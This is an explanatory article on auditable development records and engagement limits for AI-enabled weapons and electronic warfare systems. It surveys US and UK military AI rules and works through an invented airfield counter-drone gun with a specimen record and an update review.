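# Auditable development records and agreed engagement envelopes for autonomous military systems

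## Autonomous weapons, electronic warfare and why records and limits are wanted

Auditable development records and agreed engagement envelopes are two proposed safeguards for weapons and electronic warfare systems that use artificial intelligence. A development record is the documents and data that show how a system's makers specified, trained and tested it, who reviewed and approved it, and what changed afterwards. It is auditable if a qualified person outside the development team can check it and trace each claim to its evidence. An engagement envelope is the set of conditions (target type, area, time, number of engagements, surroundings, human role) under which the system may engage. An engagement is one use of force or electronic attack against one target.

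Both ideas respond to a present difficulty in overseeing new weapons. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that American military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. A few weeks later, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Quicker approval may well be sensible, but it leaves officials less time to ask questions, so they rely more on the developers' records.

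### Who selects the target

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the public debate uses American wording. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement, so a missile that steers itself onto an aircraft the pilot chose is not autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

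An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon that selects its own targets but is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot, as long as a person chooses the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular phrases: a human is "out of the loop" of an autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous one. The categories depend on the person's role in choosing targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication.

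A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new version had appeared by late September, Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. This distinction resolves part of the uncertainty in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) about how broad a group might be, but it does not resolve the article's better example. In that example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether they are still engaging what a person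 selected.

A weapon's hardware also does not determine its category, because the same system can be operated with different degrees of autonomy. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, notes that the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system each have several modes that differ in this way. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to the company's chief executive an operator makes the final decision on each target, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 describes strikes under full human control, but a 2021 United Nations report suggested that forces in Libya had used it to attack convoys without a data link to an operator. The maker disputes this.

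Autonomous weapons also predate the current alarm about them. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives onto them, has arguably met the American definition since the early 1990s. Specialists use the word "autonomous" loosely. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous one sentence after denying that anyone has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Because these details are more useful than the label for writing a record or a limit, it helps to follow the recommendation of writers at INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, to state which of a system's functions are autonomous and within what limits whenever using such a label.

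### Software that chooses for other weapons

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them with battle-management software called Delta. Such software can combine sensor feeds, assign a target and match a weapon to it, and CSIS expects it to do this without an operator soon. This kind of software does not fit well into the American categories.

A program might pick out a vehicle from sensor feeds and send the coordinates to a munition, which flies there and explodes. Together, the program and munition are plainly an autonomous weapon system, but neither is one on its own. The munition cannot select a target, so it is not autonomous. It is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon either, because no person selected the vehicle. The program does select the target, but it has no warhead, and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

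CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it sits in a munition or is the software commanding one. That seems right for the pair just described. But the paper would also include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, read literally, might cover a program that schedules ammunition lorries. A narrower definition that covers whatever selects the target, wherever it runs, would be enough.

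A weapon counts as semi-autonomous again if a person must approve its release, but that person may not exercise much judgement. An operator who has four seconds and sees only a single coordinate on the screen can do little except agree. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list deference to faulty machine advice among the risks of military AI. Their proposed criteria for extra oversight therefore cover models that only advise on lethal force.

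### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the military contest over radio waves and the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or damage an opponent's equipment. Electronic protection keeps one's own radios, radars and navigation receivers working despite such attack. Electronic support detects, identifies and locates the sources of signals, to give warning or guide a weapon.

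Software can select and jam a radar much as it can select and strike a vehicle. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), since replaced, gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

Jamming is also a large part of why armies want autonomy. Most drones today need a continuous link to a pilot, and without it they crash or drift off course. A drone that finds its own target can do without the link. But the same jamming may cut off a remote operator who is supervising the weapon. The weapon then runs unsupervised for as long as the jamming lasts, unless its designers made it stop when the link fails.

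### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Three rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, apply to most of what follows. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the same principles.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm excessive.

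These duties fall on people. Someone who fires a rifle judges a target in view, but a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance, before anyone has seen the targets and when bystanders may not yet have arrived. To do that honestly, the commander needs to know how the weapon behaves, which a development record can show, and needs some assurance that the weapon will not meet circumstances far from those considered, which an engagement envelope can provide.

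Human judgement can also fail. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in one place, and Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. This was an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force against people the operators did not mean to attack. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been his own. He argues from this that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, the officer responsible could explain afterwards what he had known and why he acted on it, and no one can question a trained model in that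 way.

### When a trained model replaces written rules

Older automatic weapons follow rules that engineers wrote. Suppose one rule treats a radar track as hostile if it flies below 300 metres, moves faster than 40 metres a second and sends no identification reply. An inspector who reads the rule knows what the weapon will do with any track, provided the radar measures correctly. The inspector can also see that the weapon will wrongly fire at a low-flying light aircraft whose transponder has failed.

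Engineers make a trained model differently. They collect examples, such as camera images labelled "drone" or "bird", and run an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. For a new image *x* and weights *w*, the model computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*, *w*), and the weapon treats the object as a drone if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Raising the threshold spares more birds but lets more drones through. The code for *f* is mostly multiplication and addition, and with different weights it could tell cats from dogs. The weights make it a drone detector, and there may be millions of them, none chosen by a person. Engineers can take a score of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten such objects are drones only if somebody has checked this, and the check holds only for conditions like those in which it took place.

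So the evidence has to come from the training data and the tests instead of the code. Test results are weaker evidence than a readable rule. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only if the trials resemble real use. Test results may not carry over to real use because models are brittle, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Performance can drop sharply outside the training conditions, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. In their example, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well at one test site may also worsen its performance in places that the training data did cover. Performance can also drift after deployment.

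Trained models differ from written rules in degree. A large rule-based system can also surprise its developers, but they can usually trace the surprise to a line of code and correct it. Correcting a trained model often means replacing its weights, which may change behaviour in cases nobody meant to alter, even though the code stays the same. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original American directive, links the directive's 2023 requirement for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit to this opacity of deep learning.

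### Three meanings of "cross-domain"

Military writers use "cross-domain" for kinds of crossing that have little in common. The name of the Pentagon's programme for connecting sensors and weapons, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has a separate word for each.

"All-domain" refers to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Moving a system between domains changes what its sensors pick up, how much clutter there is and which bystanders are likely to be near. Ramos contrasts the sky, where sensors separate objects fairly easily, with a war-torn street, where a crouching child may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Test results from the sky are almost no help in predicting how a system would perform in the street.

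"Joint" refers to the services of one country. They share a government and national law, but have their own procedures, budgets and software. The US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have a separate programme for connecting their forces, though a common superior can at least order them to agree. The Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone efforts under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

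"Combined" refers to allies. Allied countries may have signed different treaties, interpret the same treaty differently and keep secrets from one another, and no higher authority can impose a settlement on them. A system can cross one of these boundaries and not the others. For example, an army drone and an air force drone fly through the same air, and two allied navies may sail identical ships.

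### An invented airfield

This example and its numbers are invented. Four identical guns defend a military airfield on the coast of Country A against small drones. Each gun has a radar that detects moving objects up to five kilometres away, a camera that turns towards each object, and a trained classifier that scores it as drone, bird, crewed aircraft or other. The gun has a range of two kilometres and fires shells that burst close to the target.

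The system has two modes. In approval mode it shows the operator a target and waits for consent, which makes it semi-autonomous. In supervised mode it fires at anything whose drone score passes the threshold, and the operator can stop it with a button, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

Transport aircraft and a rescue helicopter use the runway, and gulls cross it all day. A public road runs 800 metres from the nearest gun, and a fishing village of 600 people lies within range. The manufacturer trained the classifier on recordings from an inland test range and sends out new weights about every three months.

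Country A's army operates two of the guns. Its air force operates a third, beside the hangars, and also directs the air traffic. Country B, an ally that bases transport aircraft there, bought the fourth gun and operates it with its own soldiers. Their orders on when they may fire come from Country B's capital.

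## What an auditable development record contains

An inspector visiting the airfield might ask why the air force lets the gun beside the hangars fire without its operator's consent. The air force could reply with several kinds of document that are easily confused with the development record.

The development record covers the period from the air force's first statement of what it wanted to the latest software change. It includes incident reports and full test reports, each of which describes one set of trials on one version of the gun. The operating log is kept separately and holds what the gun and its crew recorded during use: the time of each radar track, the classifier's score, and the button the operator pressed.

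An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) summarises the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, under which a case consists of claims, the reasoning and evidence for them, and explicit assumptions. A manufacturer can build its case on those of its suppliers. For example, a gun maker might assume that the radar measures height to within ten metres, and the radar maker's case would have to support that assumption.

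People tend to skip the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that the gun will not fire at gulls, and the evidence is two weeks of tests in February. Someone still has to argue that the results will hold in August, when the young birds are flying. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), claims and evidence without such an argument produce only an appearance of assurance.

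In a legal review, a state assesses whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to conduct these reviews, and the reviewers depend on the development record. *Compliance by Design I* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy, argues that the development process should itself be auditable so that reviewers can see how legal considerations influenced the design.

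### Four conditions for an audit

An outsider can audit a development record only if the record is complete, each claim in it can be traced to its evidence without a break, it is protected against alteration, and someone independent has access to it.

A complete record includes the failures. A developer who runs eleven test campaigns and files only the best three has written nothing false, but readers will overestimate the weapon. An auditor can detect the omission only if someone numbered the campaigns in advance, so that missing campaigns leave gaps in the sequence.

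The trace is harder to achieve, especially for trained models. In ordinary software, engineers write high-level requirements for what the system must do, then low-level requirements for how the software will do it, and then code. They can follow the links between these in both directions. The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the links at the low-level stage. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

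For a trained model, the trace has to go from a requirement to a data set, then to the version of the weights trained on that data, and then to that version's tests and approval. The air force should also be able to trace forwards from the data. If someone discovers that a contractor mislabelled a batch of helicopter images, the air force needs to find every version trained on that batch and every gun that runs one of those versions.

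American rules do not clearly require such a chain. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two imaginary programmes, an AI targeting programme and a flight-planning tool that uses no machine learning, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. The guidance explicitly covered testing the AI but only partly covered data, traceability, upkeep after delivery and human oversight. For the flight-planning tool, ordinary version control was generally enough. One analyst made all the judgements and neither programme exists, so the study cannot show what real programme offices do, but it is good evidence of what the rules leave out.

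A development record should be protected against alteration because the people who keep it are often those it could embarrass. At a minimum, a correction should be a new, dated entry that leaves the original in place.

Access depends largely on contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) points out that many commercial autonomy packages use proprietary algorithms, which limits how thoroughly governments can examine them in a legal review. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that standard British defence contracts do not secure the data rights that AI systems need. A government without a contractual right to see the training data cannot show it to an auditor. The government also needs to find an auditor, and *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports constraints on both the supply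 of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

An auditable record allows an outsider to find out whether a weapon is bad, but it does not guarantee that the weapon is good.

### The contents, item by item

The record starts with the system's intended use and its limits, which can concern places, times or types of target. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Danish-led researchers wrote with 49 specialists, recommends setting these limits before development begins and identifying uses for which AI is unsuitable. If nobody writes the limits down, a classifier developed at an inland range can end up being used on a coast, and the manufacturer and the air force can each say that the other should have known.

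The record also contains the sources and labelling of the data, which show what the model had a chance to learn. The UK Ministry of Defence wants data that are relevant to the intended conditions, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance may mean including more examples of a rare object than the real world contains, so the model learns to recognise it. Accuracy applies to the sensor as well as the label, because images from a better camera than the gun's own are a poor guide to the images the gun's camera will produce. The directive also urges care with synthetic images, because a model may respond to features that a person would ignore. Without these entries, nobody can check the data for gaps or for batches that an enemy has tampered with. Lugo and Davis add that retraining may become infeasible if nobody was responsible for maintaining the labels and documentation.

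Records of training settings and model versions show which model is in the weapon and whether anyone could build it again. The settings include the choices engineers made before training, such as how long to train, and the threshold they set afterwards. In February 2026 an American YFQ-44A Fury drone switched from one company's autonomy software to another's mid-mission, without landing. If a drone like that fires at the wrong vehicle, investigators must first find out whose software was in control, and then which version. Lugo and Davis warn that if the links between data, weights and fielded system are missing, a programme may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a flaw in the code, poisoned data or a compromised model. It also cannot confidently go back to a version that worked.

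A hazard analysis lists what the makers thought could go wrong and what they did about it. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), includes useful questions for this analysis. For each risk, the team should record whether it chose to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it, how much risk remains and how it will monitor the remaining risk. Without this analysis, testers tend to measure average performance and may never try the rare case that kills someone. Nor can anyone tell after an accident whether the makers overlooked the danger or knew about it and accepted it.

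Test entries need to record the conditions, the number of trials and every failure. Without these, a claim of "98 per cent accuracy" is almost meaningless, because the trials may all have taken place at midday in summer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* lists what an auditor would have to compare with real use: the particular article tested, the conditions, the points sampled and the measures. It also matters who ran the tests. The UK Ministry of Defence requires developers to keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to judge when it has learnt enough, and one that a different team uses to verify the result.

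Trials with operators show whether the crew can do what the design assumes. A gun's approval mode depends on an operator who can recognise a bad target in the time available, and testing the classifier cannot show whether operators can do this. Without trials, nobody knows whether operators are checking targets or approving them by reflex. The AutoPractices Project recommends that testers verify that users receive all the information they need for a lawful decision. The British directive calls for users to be involved in testing again after each retraining.

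The entry for legal advice should identify the version of the weapon the lawyers examined, the evidence they saw and the conditions they attached. A government may well keep the advice itself secret, but if the record omits these details, an official can continue to rely on advice about a weapon that has since changed.

Approvals and waivers record who accepted which risk, and on what information. The UK Ministry of Defence rates each use of AI by the ethical risk that remains after precautions. Critical ratings go to the department's second permanent under-secretary (a senior official) or, exceptionally, to ministers, while individual commands handle moderate and minor ones. A waiver is permission to skip a requirement and should include a reason and an end date. Otherwise, a temporary exception can last as long as the weapon does, and everyone involved can assume someone else approved it.

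A record of changes after fielding lets a reader check whether the weapon in service is still the one that passed the tests. The British directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a model lose an ability it had, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Changes to the surrounding equipment, such as a new processor, count too. Lugo and Davis use "procedural flattening" to mean the risk that an office will treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. Frequent updates increase this risk, and *White paper* (2026), a review of civilian research that could serve software-defined defence, expects updates every week. It describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a tool that produces a timestamped assurance record with every patch. So far the evidence for the tool comes from civilian use. The tool can keep the paperwork up to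 date, but someone still has to decide whether the new evidence is good enough.

The last part of the record covers incidents. It should include near misses, because developers can learn as much about the classifier from a refused target as from a destroyed one. The AutoPractices Project recommends comparing what happened in use with the original risk assessment and documenting whether to keep, pause, update or discontinue the system. Otherwise, each base discovers the same fault separately, and the manufacturer keeps training new versions that have it.

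### Published templates

Many of these headings come from civilian practice. AI Council Toolkit's *Model Cards and Datasheets* outlines how researchers at Google and Microsoft introduced model cards and datasheets in the late 2010s. A datasheet describes a data set, and a model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, uses to avoid, performance and limitations. Both inform prospective users of the model, but they are too short to serve as an auditable record, because a reader who doubts a performance figure on the card usually cannot trace it to the trials behind it.

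The Pentagon adapted both. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* contains forms from a 2022 study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The forms are part of CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which also includes a question about how often teams will collect new data and retrain, and an instruction to update the cards as necessary. Lugo and Davis still counted the toolkit among the Pentagon's supplementary guidance in November 2025. Its use is voluntary, however, and a programme office can complete the main planning documents without knowing about it. Another American document, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for an assurance plan covering the system's whole life, and the cards could be part of that plan.

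British guidance is newer and fits together better. The Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026 to help people apply JSP 936. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook has templates for model cards and explains that these are insufficient without data cards and system cards. A system card describes the whole product and the environment it works in, which for the guns would include the radar, the camera and the road. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* has a similar card for national security bodies, covering legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical matters. The British guidance is unfinished, though. The handbook's legal section was still in development when Whittaker wrote, and the ministry's cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point" in many respects.

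The IEEE Standards Association, part of a professional body for engineers, published a framework in 2024 that divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, from decisions made before development through to retirement. The AutoPractices Project organises its January 2026 toolkit around these stages. They are useful for checking that a record is complete, since an engineer's idea of a life cycle may leave out the political decisions at the start.

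Aviation has long certified software from its paperwork, but its standard for machine learning is unfinished. A joint European and American committee is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies behind the committee, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027. For now, a weapons programme that wants to use aviation's method has only this draft, so it would probably do best to start from the British cards and add the entries on hazards, waivers and incidents that the cards may lack.

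### A specimen for one gun

The table is a much-shortened record for the air force's gun beside the hangars. As before, everything in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Small drones within 2 km, day or night, in dry weather or rain. Not in fog. Requirement 12: the classifier must not score birds or crewed aircraft as drones. |
| Data | Set 5: 400,000 images from the inland range, May to September. Two people labelled each image and a third settled disagreements. 1,900 images show gulls, none of them over the sea. |
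| Training and version | Weights 7, from set 5 and settings file 7. Threshold 0.92. |
| Hazards | Hazard 3: the gun fires at a gull and fragments hit the road. Response: the firing software blocks the road sector. Hazard 5: the gun fires at the rescue helicopter. Response: operators use approval mode whenever it is flying. |
| Tests | Air force test centre, at the airfield, February, dry weather. The classifier missed 18 of 600 drone passes. It scored 6 of 1,200 bird passes as drones, all of them gulls in low sun, and none of 80 helicopter passes. |
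| Operator trial | 12 operators, 20 alerts each. Of the 240 alerts, 30 were false. Operators approved 4 of the 30. |
| Legal advice | 17 February, on weights 7: lawful against drones while the road block and the helicopter rule are in force. |
| Approval and waiver | Head of air force weapons, 1 March. Waived the rain test until 1 September, because no rain fell in the test period. Until then, supervised mode in dry weather only. |
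| Changes | Weights 8 arrived on 20 May. Decision pending. |
| Incidents | 14 April, approval mode: the gun proposed the rescue helicopter as a target while it was banking low over the runway. The operator refused. |

These entries rest on different kinds of support. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which concerns civilian safety-critical work, proposes that engineers label each condition that a safety guarantee depends on as proved, measured, authorised by someone entitled to do so, or assumed on evidence short of proof. The count of 18 missed drones is a measurement. The officer's permission to use supervised mode is an authorisation and provides no evidence about the classifier. The claim that February's gulls resemble August's is an assumption. Proof is possible only where engineers wrote rules. For example, they might prove that the firing software never fires while the barrel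 points at the road, provided the bearing sensor is accurate.

In the note supplied with weights 8, the manufacturer promises fewer false alarms over water. When the weights arrive, the record should trigger a series of checks, even though the code and the threshold have not changed and a busy office might otherwise install the file as routine maintenance.

The test centre starts with the data. Set 6 adds 30,000 images of gulls to set 5. The manufacturer's staff recorded these images at this airfield in February, on the same days as the official tests. The new model may therefore have trained on the same birds that appear in the test recordings. A good score on those recordings would prove little, so the centre records another 1,200 bird passes in June.

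The centre then runs both versions on the new bird passes and the old drone passes, since nobody has trained on those. Weights 7 score seven birds as drones and weights 8 only one, so the manufacturer's note was accurate. But weights 8 miss 45 of the 600 drones, up from 18, and most of the newly missed ones are small and white. The model is apparently now more likely to classify a pale object in the sky as a gull. Because of the April incident, the centre also adds a test with 40 passes by a banking helicopter. The 80 earlier helicopter passes had all been level flight. Each version scores three of the 40 new passes as drones.

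These results go to the people who must review their own entries. The safety engineers reconsider the hazard to parked aircraft from drones that get through. The operators repeat their trial, because crews who see fewer false alerts may check each alert less carefully. The legal adviser decides whether the advice on weights 7 still holds given the helicopter result. The head of air force weapons then refuses weights 8, asks for a version trained on white drones and banking helicopters, and writes down why. A different officer might have accepted weights 8 with a lower threshold to catch more drones, but that change would also require the tests to start again.

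Country B might install weights 8 on its own gun anyway. The four guns would look the same but behave differently, so each gun needs its own version entry.

### The objection from opacity

Suppose all of this is in order and the gun then shoots at a gull in good light, in conditions it had handled hundreds of times. The record contains the input data, the settings and the output scores, but it doesn't show how the weights turned this image into a high score. A critic may say that the record therefore leaves out the one decision that matters, and that its length could make officials more confident than they should be.

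The UK Ministry of Defence's directive accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person would understand. The ministry considers the system's performance to be what matters, and holds that tests can establish the overall level of risk even when individual decisions remain obscure. That is a reasonable answer for an officer deciding whether to approve the gun, who needs to know how often it will go wrong. It is much less useful to someone whose relative was hit by the shell, because a low error rate does not explain why that particular error happened.

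The record can still narrow down the explanation. If the air force kept the exact weights and the camera image, investigators can run the model again and alter the image a little at a time. They might remove the strip of sea behind the bird and find that the score drops from 0.95 to 0.3. They can then search the training data and perhaps discover that nearly every picture with water in it showed a drone. These tests don't fully explain the model's reasoning, and sometimes the search will find nothing. But investigators can't run them at all if the manufacturer has overwritten the weights or nobody knows which version was running.

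Legal judgments also concern people's conduct, and much of the relevant evidence can be understood without interpreting the model's weights, provided that somebody recorded it at the time. The record should show whether anyone tested the gun against gulls in that light and, if it failed, who learnt of the failure and who approved the gun regardless. An officer who accepted six errors in 1,200 in writing is in a different position from one whose staff never passed on the figure, and both differ from a manufacturer who left the figure out.

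The worry about false confidence is harder to dismiss, because a record of several thousand pages can satisfy every condition for an audit and still go unread. This may be why the AutoPractices Project asks organisations to ensure that people read and understand the documentation on training data as well as write it. The project also warns against reducing evaluation to a checklist. Having the approving officer write a page on the known weaknesses in their own words would partly address the problem, since that is difficult to do without having read about them. Sometimes the right response to a complete record is to refuse the weapon. Under the British directive, gaps in requirements, traceability and predictability will present too much risk in some applications, and the armed forces must not adopt AI there.

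## National rules that require records and reviews

The buying government's demands mostly determine whether anyone keeps a record like the one for the hangar gun. The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the American Directive 3000.09, which supplied the definitions used earlier. It is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

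### What Directive 3000.09 requires of every weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Designers must choose technology and data that are transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a development record, but it does not define "relevant personnel", so the developer's own engineers might qualify. The department's ethical principles for AI, which also apply, add that design procedures and documentation should be auditable. Neither passage specifies how long anyone must keep the documents or whether they should include failed tests.

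The testing duties are firmer. A service must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent, and look for unexpected behaviour. "Failure" includes operator error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code, so a gun that shoots at the wrong aircraft because of an enemy decoy still counts as a failure. The directive calls for a risk of unintended engagements that is acceptable given the mission, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

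Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data. This is sensible because someone will eventually have to correct a fault in the field, but test results can go out of date quickly when a weapon is easy to change. The directive therefore requires further tests after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. The service must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that make new tests necessary, such as the appearance of young gulls at the airfield in August.

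### The two senior reviews

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering the weapon for production. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, but not experiments or exercises.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
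|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and tactics show that they can |
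| Tests | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later changes | No separate check | Someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

All three officials must agree each time, so any of them can stop a weapon. The directive also limits the time and area of an engagement, and officials check the design against those limits in the review before formal development. A working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports the reviewers. All its members are federal employees or serving officers, which may make them independent of the manufacturer, but they all work for the department seeking the weapon.

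Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous ones. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, including some electronic attack, against equipment.

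If the invented airfield were American, its guns would therefore be exempt, because they defend a staffed base against drones and an operator can stop them. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, so the road 800 metres away doesn't affect it, nor does the fact that the classifier once proposed a rescue helicopter as a target. If the army moved a gun to the front and set it to fire at passing vehicles by itself, it would need both reviews. The directive calls for officials to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt. An auditor should ask for that record early, because it shows which uses the officials had in mind.

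A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". In the specimen record, weights 8 missed far more drones than weights 7, although the code had not changed. A strict official would probably consider that substantial, but one short of time might treat it as an update that needs no new review. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

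Any of the four officials who sit on the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive those reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver covers nothing else, and other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality reviewed. The directive does not require the waiver to have an end date.

### What is publicly known about the reviews

In 2019 the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet required a senior review. This is partly explained by the exemptions, which cover supervised air defence, the main use that American forces had made of autonomy in weapons. Outsiders therefore had no past decisions from which to judge how strict the reviewers were.

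Officials have since disclosed very little. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It notes that no report contradicts this, but that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Little can be inferred from the directive's text alone, because it sets out a procedure and does not list what has passed. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

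The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator. In June 2026, however, an unnamed defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may be right about what the forces do in practice, but a commander could abandon that practice without breaking the directive.

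Congress knows more than the public about what the Pentagon is doing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how it has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year, to get this information. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The directive doesn't mention end dates for waivers, and this notice partly makes up for that, although the expected duration is not binding.

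The 2026 act also requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and the method must cover development documentation. The method is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A gun's classifier with a few dozen trained operators could fall below that threshold even if many people live within the gun's range.

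### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. A search found no new version published by 6 December 2026. The Pentagon did issue separate guidance on developing software with AI, which took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

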